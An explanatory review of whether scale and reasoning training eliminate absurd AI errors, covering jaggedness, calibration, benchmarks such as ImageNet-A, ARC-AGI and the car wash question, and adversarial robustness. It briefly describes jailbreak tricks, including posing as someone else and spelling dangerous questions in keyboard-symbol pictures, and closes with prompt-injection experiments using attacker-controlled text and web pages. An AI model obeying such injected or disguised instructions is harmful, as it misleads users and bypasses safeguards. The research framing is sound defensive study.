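# Do scale and reasoning training eliminate absurd AI errors?

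## What is an absurd AI error, and why might scale or reasoning remove it?

An absurd AI error is a mistake that a person competent at the task would not make and would recognise at once. Recommending glue as a pizza topping is an absurd error, but getting a hard integral wrong is not, because competent people do that too. Absurd errors matter more because capable systems also make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged" because the systems excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. Gupta, in *A Gold-Medal Mathematician That Can’t Read a Clock*, cites an example from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which systems that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad read an analog clock correctly 50.1% of the time. In September 2026, Bhatia (2026) wrote in *How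 a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* that AI models "can still make basic blunders".

Developers have improved their models mainly by making them larger and by training them to reason step by step. People disagree about whether either method removes absurd errors or only makes them less common.

The definition compares models with humans, so it has to specify which humans. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. They point out that people are uneven too, so they count a model as jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern. Their index measures how widely a model's scores spread across tasks, with each score expressed in standard deviations from the human average. In a worked example with just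 two tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, giving an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it in visual reasoning, and the index fell to 0.91.

An optimist would predict this sort of change, though two tests cannot establish a trend. Gemini 3 Pro solved 75% of the visual puzzles, compared with a human average of 64.2%, but we can't tell from these figures whether the puzzles it missed were ones that nearly every adult solves.

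### Four properties of a system's errors

People who argue about absurd errors often conflate four things that can vary independently: how often a system errs, how human-like its errors are, how confident it is when wrong, and whether an opponent can provoke an error. Imagine two systems that each answer 99 of 100 tax questions correctly. The first makes a mistake about cross-border pensions, as an accountant might. The second accepts a claim that a seven-year-old has three grandchildren. Their error rates are identical, but an accountant reviewing the work would know where to look for mistakes only with the first system. If the second system gave its grandchildren answer a low confidence score, the accountant could find that error too. Now suppose a fraudster discovers an odd phrase that makes either system approve any deduction. Honest customers never type the phrase, so the error rate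 on their questions stays at 1%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, built separate measures for several of these properties, because an average success rate cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. They also separated two aspects of confidence. Calibration measures whether, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, while discrimination measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help anyone find the wrong answers. The tests left out deliberate attacks, so a good score doesn't show that a system would resist the fraudster.

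### The case that AI errors are a different kind of error

Schneier and Sanders argued in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (January 2025) that AI errors differ from human errors more in their weirdness than in their frequency or severity. People make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, and those mistakes cluster, so someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They tend to admit ignorance in the areas where they make mistakes, so someone who is bad at calculus will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know".

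On this account, large language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) behave differently. Their errors are scattered across subjects, so a calculus mistake might be as likely as the claim that cabbages eat goats, and wrong answers are worded as confidently as right ones. A business that consults a model about profits must therefore worry about mistakes over what money is, as well as mistakes about profit.

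Absurd AI errors are a practical worry because societies have built their safeguards around human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because attention flags. Hospital staff write on a limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. These safeguards work because people know roughly when and where other people slip. That knowledge would not help them catch errors that are scattered and confident.

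Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the weirdness is more human than it first appears. Small changes in a question's wording can drastically change a model's answer, but pollsters see the same in people. Models favour familiar place names, which resembles the human habit of judging by whatever comes to mind first. Like people, some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as posing as someone else, also work on people. But one group got a model to answer dangerous questions by spelling them out in pictures made of keyboard symbols, which would fool no human.

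The essay relies on examples and does not measure how scattered the errors are. Errors that look random when people group them by subject might still follow a pattern that people do not think to look for, such as how rarely a topic appeared in the training text. Part of the description is also out of date. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent ones, but consistency between repeated attempts at the same task had improved little.

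### Why more scale should help

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called parameters. In the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the network's output is wrong. Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training.

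Scale might help because a larger collection of text contains more unusual cases, and a larger network can retain more of them. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) tested this on factual questions by counting the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy depended on this count, and larger models did better on rare facts. But the study estimated that models would need to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the training data. That estimate is four years old and applies to models answering from memory. Giving the models documents to consult reduced the problem.

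Wider coverage in the training data does more to fix ignorance than absurdity, though. A person who has never heard of a politician still knows that he did not die before he was born. A model that makes this error fails to apply a very common fact to an uncommon case, and it is less obvious that more examples would fix that.

### Why reasoning training should help

Reasoning training goes at this more directly. It is reinforcement learning, that is, training by reward, that teaches a model to work through a problem in a long chain of text before it answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described one version in detail. The model makes 16 attempts at a question with a known answer, and a program checks the final answers. The algorithm then scores each attempt against its group:

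advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts are right and each earns a reward of 1 (setting aside a second reward for correct formatting), the average reward is 0.25. A right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right attempts more probable. The reward doesn't prescribe how to reason, but during training the chains grew longer and began to include passages re-examining earlier steps, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

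Longer chains use more test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses for one answer, whether by thinking longer or by searching through more possibilities. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the company's reasoning model o1, reported that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time. On the same AIME papers, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%.

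Reasoning might remove absurd errors by giving the model a chance to catch a bad first answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something "dark as night" that is ground and then drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube", and explained that a sugar cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

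*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves that self-checking raises accuracy as long as the errors in the checking stay within bounds, so the checker need not be strong. In practice, however, reasoning models rarely correct wrong answers when they recheck them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. After a model first reached a candidate answer, over 90% of its re-examinations left that answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The re-examinations added between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

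Kang and colleagues also trained ordinary models on worked solutions containing different amounts of re-examination. Models trained on solutions with six candidate answers were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on solutions with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. So reasoning training does help, at least in mathematics, but mainly by making the model's first answer more likely to be right. There is less evidence that it helps a model look back at an absurd answer and withdraw it, though the study would have missed any slip that a model corrected before reaching its first candidate answer.

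In *LLMs are not like you and me*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, doubts that more training of this general kind will be enough. He holds that language models never form proper models of the world, such as a working grasp of time, against which they could check an answer. His evidence includes an illustrated list of Canadian prime ministers from OpenAI's GPT-5, in its thinking mode, in which William Lyon Mackenzie King died before he was born. Image generation may be partly responsible for that error, but GPT-5 also left Winston Churchill and Tony Blair out of a text list of British prime ministers with an R in their names. These single answers, from a model that OpenAI has since replaced, show that reasoning training had not eliminated absurd errors by then, but not how common such errors were.

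### Average and worst-case performance

Nearly all the figures above are averages over a set of questions. Worst-case performance is how a system does on the inputs that are hardest for it, including inputs that an opponent chooses. Suppose a system can receive a million different inputs, all equally common, and errs on 10,000 of them. If retraining cuts the 10,000 to ten, the average error rate falls from 1% to 0.001%, but worst-case performance has not improved. The system still fails on some inputs, and an opponent who knows one of them can submit it repeatedly.

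The ten are now much harder to find by guessing at random, which would take about 100,000 tries instead of about 100. That helps against a casual opponent, but a determined one can start from a near miss and adjust it, which is how researchers construct many adversarial examples (inputs built to make a model err). Ordinary training also does little to fix the ten, because it reduces total error over the training examples, and an input that almost never occurs among them adds almost nothing to that total.

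Rare failures can go unnoticed even when no opponent is involved. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, and a test of a million has about a 63% chance.

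Wider use can also increase the number of common errors, even as systems become more reliable. A system that gives a million answers a year and gets 1% wrong makes 10,000 errors. If its successor gets only 0.1% wrong but gives 100 million answers a year, it makes 100,000. The total falls only if the error rate drops faster than use grows. Gupta reports that documented AI incidents rose from 233 to 362 in 2025, and rightly adds that wider use and better reporting explain part of the rise, so the count is not a failure rate.

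Whether the error rate or the total number of errors matters more depends on who is affected. A single user is better off with the newer system. Society is too, if people would otherwise have done the same 100 million tasks and made a million errors, a rate of 1%. But a court or hospital that has to deal with the errors faces ten times as many as with the older system, and it may be less prepared for them if they are strange.

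The optimistic view of scale and reasoning training therefore contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Absurd errors become rarer.
2. The errors that remain become more human-like, or at least more predictable.
3. No absurd error remains for an opponent to find.

Researchers can settle the claim about rarity for each task by repeating the same tests on successive models. Testing the claim about predictability requires recording which items a model gets wrong and comparing them with the items people get wrong. The claim about opponents is the hardest to establish because someone must actively try to make the system fail, and an unsuccessful attempt shows only that this person found no failures using this method.

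## Which absurd errors have disappeared as models improved?

Researchers have tracked some absurd errors long enough to compare several generations of models on the same test. On most of these tests the errors have become much rarer, and on a few the best models now match or beat people. The longest record is of errors models make with photographs.

### Photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong

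An image classifier assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that classifiers got wrong. They called the collection ImageNet-A, after ImageNet, the field's standard set of labelled pictures. They kept only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so that mistakes would be egregious, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, and not minor, like mixing up two breeds of terrier.

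To find the photographs, the researchers downloaded pictures of each category from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. They deleted a picture if either version classified it correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear and chose clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 filter cut 81,413 downloads to 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes cut those to 1,452, and the researchers picked 80.

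The ImageNet-A photographs were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, but other classifiers failed on them too. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them, got about 2% right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on everyday pictures from the same categories. Classifiers labelled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The team estimated that its own graduate students got about 90% of ImageNet-A right. Ten times as much data raised accuracy by less than 10%, so more data seemed unlikely to help much at the time.

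Three years later the problem had largely gone. *Model soups* (2022) reports 94.17% accuracy on ImageNet-A for a large image model made by averaging the parameters of several trained versions. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% for a model not trained on ImageNet's own labelled pictures. Both figures are above the estimate for the graduate students.

*Perception Encoder* also lists results for models of different sizes from the same family. In the SigLIP 2 family, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises from 55.0% with 0.1 billion parameters to 84.3% with 0.3 billion and 90.5% with 1.1 billion. Size does not account for the whole gain, since the smallest model also works from lower-resolution images. Training matters too, as the 0.3-billion-parameter Perception Encoder scored 89.0%, about the same as a rival with 17.5 billion parameters.

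The rise from 2% to 94% overstates the progress because of how the team picked the photographs. Their filter removed the ones ResNet-50 classified correctly, which included about 89% of the dragonfly downloads, so ResNet-50 was not hopeless at dragonflies. A later classifier that made as many mistakes, but on different dragonflies, would do well on ImageNet-A without being more accurate overall.

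The standard ImageNet test, which uses ordinary photographs, helps to separate the two effects. Between the smallest and the largest of those SigLIP 2 models, the error rate fell by about a third on this test, from 21.8% to 15.0%, and by about four-fifths on ImageNet-A, from 45.0% to 9.5%. The larger model is better, but ImageNet-A overstates the improvement. Part of the difference between the two declines may also be because many of the remaining mistakes on the standard test could be confusions between similar categories, such as the terriers, which a person might make as well.

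### Puzzles and games that people find easy

Other tests are built from tasks that ordinary people can do. One is SimpleBench, a set of basic reasoning questions on which nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The preview version of OpenAI's first reasoning model scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4%, which shrank the gap from 42 points to about seven. But the human average is based on only nine people, so if one of them had scored 20 points lower, it would have dropped by more than two points.

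The ARC-AGI tests, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, are meant to pose problems that people can solve without special knowledge and that a model cannot answer from memory. In the first two tests, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Both are now close to solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September 2026 model, lists scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

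ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, but the best model at release scored 0.50%. Newer models did no better at first. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

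The score reflects both whether a player finishes and how many actions it uses, so 62.7% is not the share of games that Astra completed. ARC Prize writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected models, even when they succeeded, to need many more actions than people. It found instead that the difficulty is in working out how a game operates, and that once a frontier model has done so, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

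OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9% on the same test. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each new screen of the game, controls how much of the earlier play it can still see, and carries out its moves. ARC Prize obtained 62.7% with its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The 99.9% run used a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this harness changes two settings, but says the changes match real use better and do not target ARC-AGI-3 specifically.

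The 0.50% score from March was measured without those features, so the like-for-like comparison is with 62.7%, which is still a steep rise in six months. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, and the extra 37 points come from the software around the model. A customer who uses Astra with those features might reasonably care more about the higher figure.

ARC-AGI-3 is only indirect evidence about absurd errors, because failing to figure out an unfamiliar game is not the same as saying something absurd. The test does weaken one argument for expecting absurd errors to persist, which is that models cannot cope with simple situations that are new to them.

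### Questions that language models used to fail

Critics of language models have long collected questions that the models answer foolishly. Andrew Gelman's blog post *Retroactively Validated Hype* reprints some recent examples from the economist Gary Smith, one of the more persistent collectors. In one, Abhijit Mahabal described to OpenAI's o1 a version of chess in which bishops and knights swap both starting squares and moves. This changes only the names of the pieces, but o1 praised the variant for adding a new layer of complexity. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then suggested recarving the bishops and knights to look like each other, which restores ordinary chess exactly. After 28 seconds, o1 produced 1,406 words of misguided strategy advice.

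In a simpler test, Smith proposed playing noughts and crosses on a grid turned 90 degrees and asked which direction would be harder for experts. The model's answer was to turn it to the left.

Readers of the blog tried the same questions on later models. One reported that GPT-5.2, in thinking mode, immediately identified the trick in the chess question. Another found that the fast version of Gemini 3 failed "miserably", while the thinking version identified the mistake when asked to redo the exercise. On the rotated grid, Gemini 3 Pro answered that a single turn before play leaves the game unchanged. Each result came from a single attempt, and one reader pointed out that the models could have found the answer online, where the readers had found the question.

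The best-documented question of this kind dates from February 2026, when a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all said to walk, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) put the question to each model through his company Opper's service. Eleven answered correctly when asked once. When he asked each model ten times, only five were right every time, and 33 were never right. Some of the single correct answers had been luck. Perplexity's Sonar, for example, first said "drive" because walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. In the ten repeats it gave the same argument but concluded "walk" each time.

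Newer models and reasoning did better in several of Wunderlich's comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 was right ten times out of ten, while every other Anthropic model he tested scored zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored four and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored ten. Grok 4.1 scored eight with reasoning and zero without. But GPT-5 scored seven while the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored zero, and the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored ten.

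Of 10,000 people who got the same question with two buttons to choose from, only 71.5% said drive, and the rest said walk. The mistake probably still counts as absurd, because the definition concerns someone competent at the task who is paying attention, and anyone who tapped the wrong button would see the problem as soon as someone mentioned the car. But the result is a reason not to assume that people answer every easy question correctly.

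A model that answers correctly with one prompt can also fail with another. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials when given a short instruction on how to structure its reasoning. When the same instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the model answered "drive" in none of 20 trials with one such prompt and in six of 20 with another. None of these car wash tests includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest models of September 2026.

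### Do developers just patch the famous failures?

Sceptics attribute models' success on old questions to training specific to those questions. Smith holds that language models are bad at prompts even slightly different from their training text. If he is right, a model that now answers the chess question correctly does so because the question became famous, and it should fail a new question of the same kind. A commenter on Gelman's post suspects that whenever a critic demonstrates a glitch, the company generates a lot of data to train the model out of it.

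Another commenter says developers could do this by training the model to imitate good answers written by people, or by ranking several of the model's own answers and training it towards the better ones. They could also add an instruction to the hidden text that precedes each conversation. The commenter adds that such minor updates always change the model's answers to other questions in unpredictable ways, so it is hard to fix the answer to only one question.

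Gelman thinks that when a critic publishes a failure, the many capable people at AI companies work on a more general fix than a patch, and that claims that were hype one year often come true the next. Marcus, by contrast, thinks language models lack a working model of the world, and training on each published failure would not give them one.

The dispute is partly testable, because a narrow patch should help with the published question and close copies of it, while a general improvement should also help with unpublished questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 new everyday dilemmas for *The Model Says Walk*. Each has the same structure as the car wash question, in which an obvious cue favours one option and an unstated requirement rules it out. They had people check each dilemma, and they finalised the wording before testing any model on it.

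They also paired each dilemma with a near-identical one in which the requirement no longer holds. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. The pairing is there to catch a specific way of being right by accident. A model that always says "drive" passes the car wash question, but it will also say "drive" to someone who is just going there to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues therefore score each model by a difference:

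selectivity = (share of cautious choices when the requirement applies) − (share of cautious choices when it does not)

The "cautious choice" is the one that satisfies the requirement, such as driving. A model that always makes this choice scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. The scores for five of the ten models are below, along with the scores of the people who rated the dilemmas.

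| Tested by Li and colleagues | Cautious choice, requirement applies | Cautious choice, requirement removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

The scores in the left-hand column are evidence against the patching theory, because the dilemmas were new and most of the models handled nearly all of them. DeepSeek R1 came out a year before the car wash question spread, so its high score cannot be the result of a patch for that question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car wash question wrong in all ten of Wunderlich's attempts but handled 94% of the new dilemmas.

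The car wash question is unusually hard for its kind. On a separate set of questions, Li and colleagues found that 14 models averaged 61.5% when something had to be physically present at the destination, and between 82% and 93% for other kinds of hidden requirement, such as a service that a shop does not offer. The car wash question went viral because several well-known chatbots failed it, so it is not representative of easy questions.

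The second column gives the sceptics more support. All ten models made the cautious choice too often when nothing called for it, and nine were less selective than the human raters. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings decided which dilemmas stayed in the test. Li and colleagues also tried an instruction that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions where a requirement applied, but it did not improve the model's selectivity on the paired dilemmas. A developer who adopted the instruction would have seen fewer of the original failures, but the model would have been no better at telling when a requirement mattered.

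They looked more closely at seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model had accounted for the need to have the car there, distance should make no difference. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need to bring the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" at every distance, because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away and the shift was enough to outweigh it.

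So at least some correct answers come from a general lean towards caution. This lean is broader than a patch for one question, so it carries over to new dilemmas, but it is cruder than noticing what the task requires. The models in this part of the study were open and mostly fairly small, so the same may not hold for the strongest systems.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested models on 1,145 new, harder questions. Each question includes something impossible, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water or paying with a photograph of banknotes, along with numbers that can lead a model to start calculating instead of noticing the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 scored best but avoided this trap only 54.8% of the time. In 31.1% of cases, it carried out the whole task without objecting.

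Newer versions from two companies still did better than older ones. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by about ten points, and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by about four. DeepSeek's score fell from 23.8% for R1 to 14.4% for V4 Pro, though V4 Pro ignored the problem completely less often. Wu and colleagues also found that models that had fallen into a trap could usually supply the relevant fact when asked about it separately, so missing knowledge was not the main cause of the errors. For example, models did calculations that assumed a lighter would work under water, although they could state that it doesn't.

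Visual tasks show a similar weakness in the newest models. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results from October 2026 on 24 kinds of task, including counting points, fitting jigsaw pieces and folding shapes. GPT-6 Astra got 92.6% right on the main questions and 80.6% on a set that differs from the benchmark's training examples. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 71.3% to 48.7%. Some of these tasks may be hard for people too, so not every miss is an absurd error, but doing well on one version of a task does not guarantee doing well on another.

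### Why people keep finding new examples

The low scores on Wu and colleagues' questions should be discounted like those on ImageNet-A. Wu and colleagues tested each candidate question on a strong reasoning model. If the model spotted the trap in a naturally worded question, they had the question rewritten to hide the trap better, and they kept the versions that the model failed. They state that their result does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. The scoring is also strict, because a model fails if it notices the impossibility only after it has started calculating.

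Anyone who searches like this will find failures in any model that still has some. A new list of blunders therefore shows that absurd errors remain, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. A high score on an old list shows that the model no longer makes those particular errors, but not how many others it makes.

Public attention similarly filters which errors people see. A model with millions of users produces thousands of absurd errors even if it rarely makes mistakes, and the funniest few spread online. A successor ten times more reliable would still produce enough for a viral post every week, so people who judge by what they see online could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

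A fairer test would give old and new models the same new questions, written without checking them against any model. Li and colleagues' paired dilemmas come close to this. On those, the five strongest models overlooked a real requirement at most 4% of the time, about as often as the human raters did. But they inferred a requirement that wasn't there in 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 10% for people.

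## Do larger models withstand inputs built to mislead them?

In most of the tests above, every model answers the same fixed list of questions. An opponent, however, can keep changing an input until the model fails. Researchers have studied these attacks longest on images, where they can specify exactly how much the opponent may change.

### A few shades per pixel

A digital picture stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. In the most common test, the attacker may change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Researchers write this limit as 8/255. Changes that small are usually hard to see, so a person who recognised the original will usually recognise the altered picture too.

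The limit still leaves the attacker many options. CIFAR-10, the standard collection for this test, holds tiny pictures of ten kinds of object and animal, such as trucks, ships and frogs. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers for the color of each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Within the limit, each number can take up to 17 values, so a single picture has up to 17^3,072 permitted versions, a figure with nearly 3,800 digits.

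Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly in every permitted version. Nobody can check every version, so researchers run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and count a picture as correct if all four fail. The measured figure may be too high, because another attack might have worked, but it can't be too low. However, the test assumes that the attacker knows the model's parameters, and few real attackers do.

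The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters θ that

minimise: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, f is the model with parameters θ, and δ is a change within the limit. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the δ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts θ to reduce that loss.

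Suppose the loss on a picture of a frog is 0.1, but changing its colors by a few shades in one particular way raises it to 3. Ordinary training uses the loss of 0.1 and hardly adjusts the model, while adversarial training uses the loss of 3. Adversarial training thus addresses rare inputs that ordinary training neglects, but it takes a lot of computation because the developer has to search for a damaging change at every training step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step search makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

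Robustness has improved slowly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, report that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44%, with a method by Madry and colleagues, to 71% about six years later. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 74% in 2024, which still seems to be the record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists their model first in RobustBench, the field's public ranking, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in that ranking, none published after 2024. The lack of newer entries may mean that researchers are stuck or that they have moved on to other problems. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the best models are almost 100% accurate.

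### What more computation buys

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to find out how far computation alone could raise robust accuracy. They varied the size of the model, the length of training, the thoroughness of the search for damaging changes, and whether the training set included a million synthetic pictures. They then fitted a curve to the best result at each level of computation:

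robust accuracy = C × (computation)^0.01

With an exponent this small, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by only about 1.023. That would raise a model from 60% to 61.4%, and a hundred times the computation would raise it to 62.8%. The same researchers report that ordinary accuracy improves much faster with computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues used a formula with a floor:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

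N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. A larger model shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects E. More realistic synthetic pictures lower E, but even with perfectly realistic ones, robust accuracy would level off near 90% under the formula. Reaching the human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. That is nearly a billion times as many operations as their record model took, which was a little over 10^21.

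Both studies find that scale gives poor returns, but the exponent of 0.01 probably understates the returns that are possible. Debenedetti and colleagues spent much of their extra computation on longer training and more thorough searches, and used at most a million synthetic pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used up to 300 million, and found that earlier record-holders had divided their computation badly between model size and data. By dividing it better, they matched the previous record with 20% less training computation. Better training choices therefore help, but nowhere near enough to make up a factor of a billion.

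### Altered pictures that people misread

A model that plateaus at 90% may be doing about as well as people would. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated from this small study that about 10% of all the altered pictures no longer fit their original labels. One was originally a picture of a horse, but after the attack people disagreed that it showed one.

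The model gets about 26 of 100 attacked pictures wrong, and people misread about ten. If those ten are all among the model's 26, only about 16 of its errors are ones that people would not make. The other ten aren't absurd, because a competent person looking at the same picture would give the same "wrong" answer. Measuring models against a perfect score on this test is therefore misleading. They still fall about 16 points short of people, which is a lot when there are only ten familiar categories.

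Even this comparison favors people, because the attacker knew the model's parameters and tuned every change to them, while nobody can tune a picture to a particular person's brain. Bartoldson and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people misread pictures altered to fool ordinary classifiers, but only when they had little time to look. Pictures altered to fool robust classifiers could mislead people even when they had longer. An attacker can fool an ordinary classifier by adding what looks like faint noise, but often has to change what the picture appears to show to fool a robust one. Adversarial training thus reduces the number of errors and makes some of the remaining ones less absurd.

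### Larger models without adversarial training

Most developers of large image models don't use adversarial training, so it matters whether size helps without it. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They counted a failure whenever a model classified the original picture correctly and the altered one wrongly. The failure rate was 13.4 points lower with a tenfold increase in parameters and 3.2 points lower with a tenfold increase in training data. The two figures can't simply be added, because the larger models also tended to have more training data.

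Thirteen points is a large gain, but none of the six kinds of change averaged in the failure rate is an optimised attack. They are random perturbations, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture, manipulated objects, common corruptions, and artistic renderings such as drawings. The researchers put no limit on how visible a change could be, and they did not search for the version that would do the most damage to a given model. Their result shows that larger models cope better with odd or damaged pictures, but it is little guide to how they would perform in the worst case against someone who adjusts each picture to the model.

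People are much better than the models even at this easier test. Six participants stayed above 93% accuracy at every strength of one geometric pattern, while several of the models got much worse at the faintest. After the researchers trained ResNet-50 on pictures with these patterns, it could cope with patterns of a new shape but not with new colours.

Developers have made progress against optimised attacks by combining size with adversarial training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, cite a project called AdvXL, which trained a model of about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The model reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet, more than ten points above earlier work, and 83.9% on unaltered pictures. The attacker could change each pixel by only 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 limit, so the 71% is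 not comparable with the CIFAR-10 record. The result still shows that progress has not been as slow on every benchmark as on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures.

### Does thinking longer help?

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI think the field has made little progress. They quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said in 2024 that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". They argue that this is partly because adversarial training requires the developer to know in advance what kinds of change an attacker might make. Developers can therefore train against a new kind of attack only after someone has found it.

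The researchers proposed test-time compute as a more general defence and tested it on two early versions of o1. In one set of experiments, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions to say something else. They did not train the models against any of these attacks and varied only how long the models reasoned before answering.

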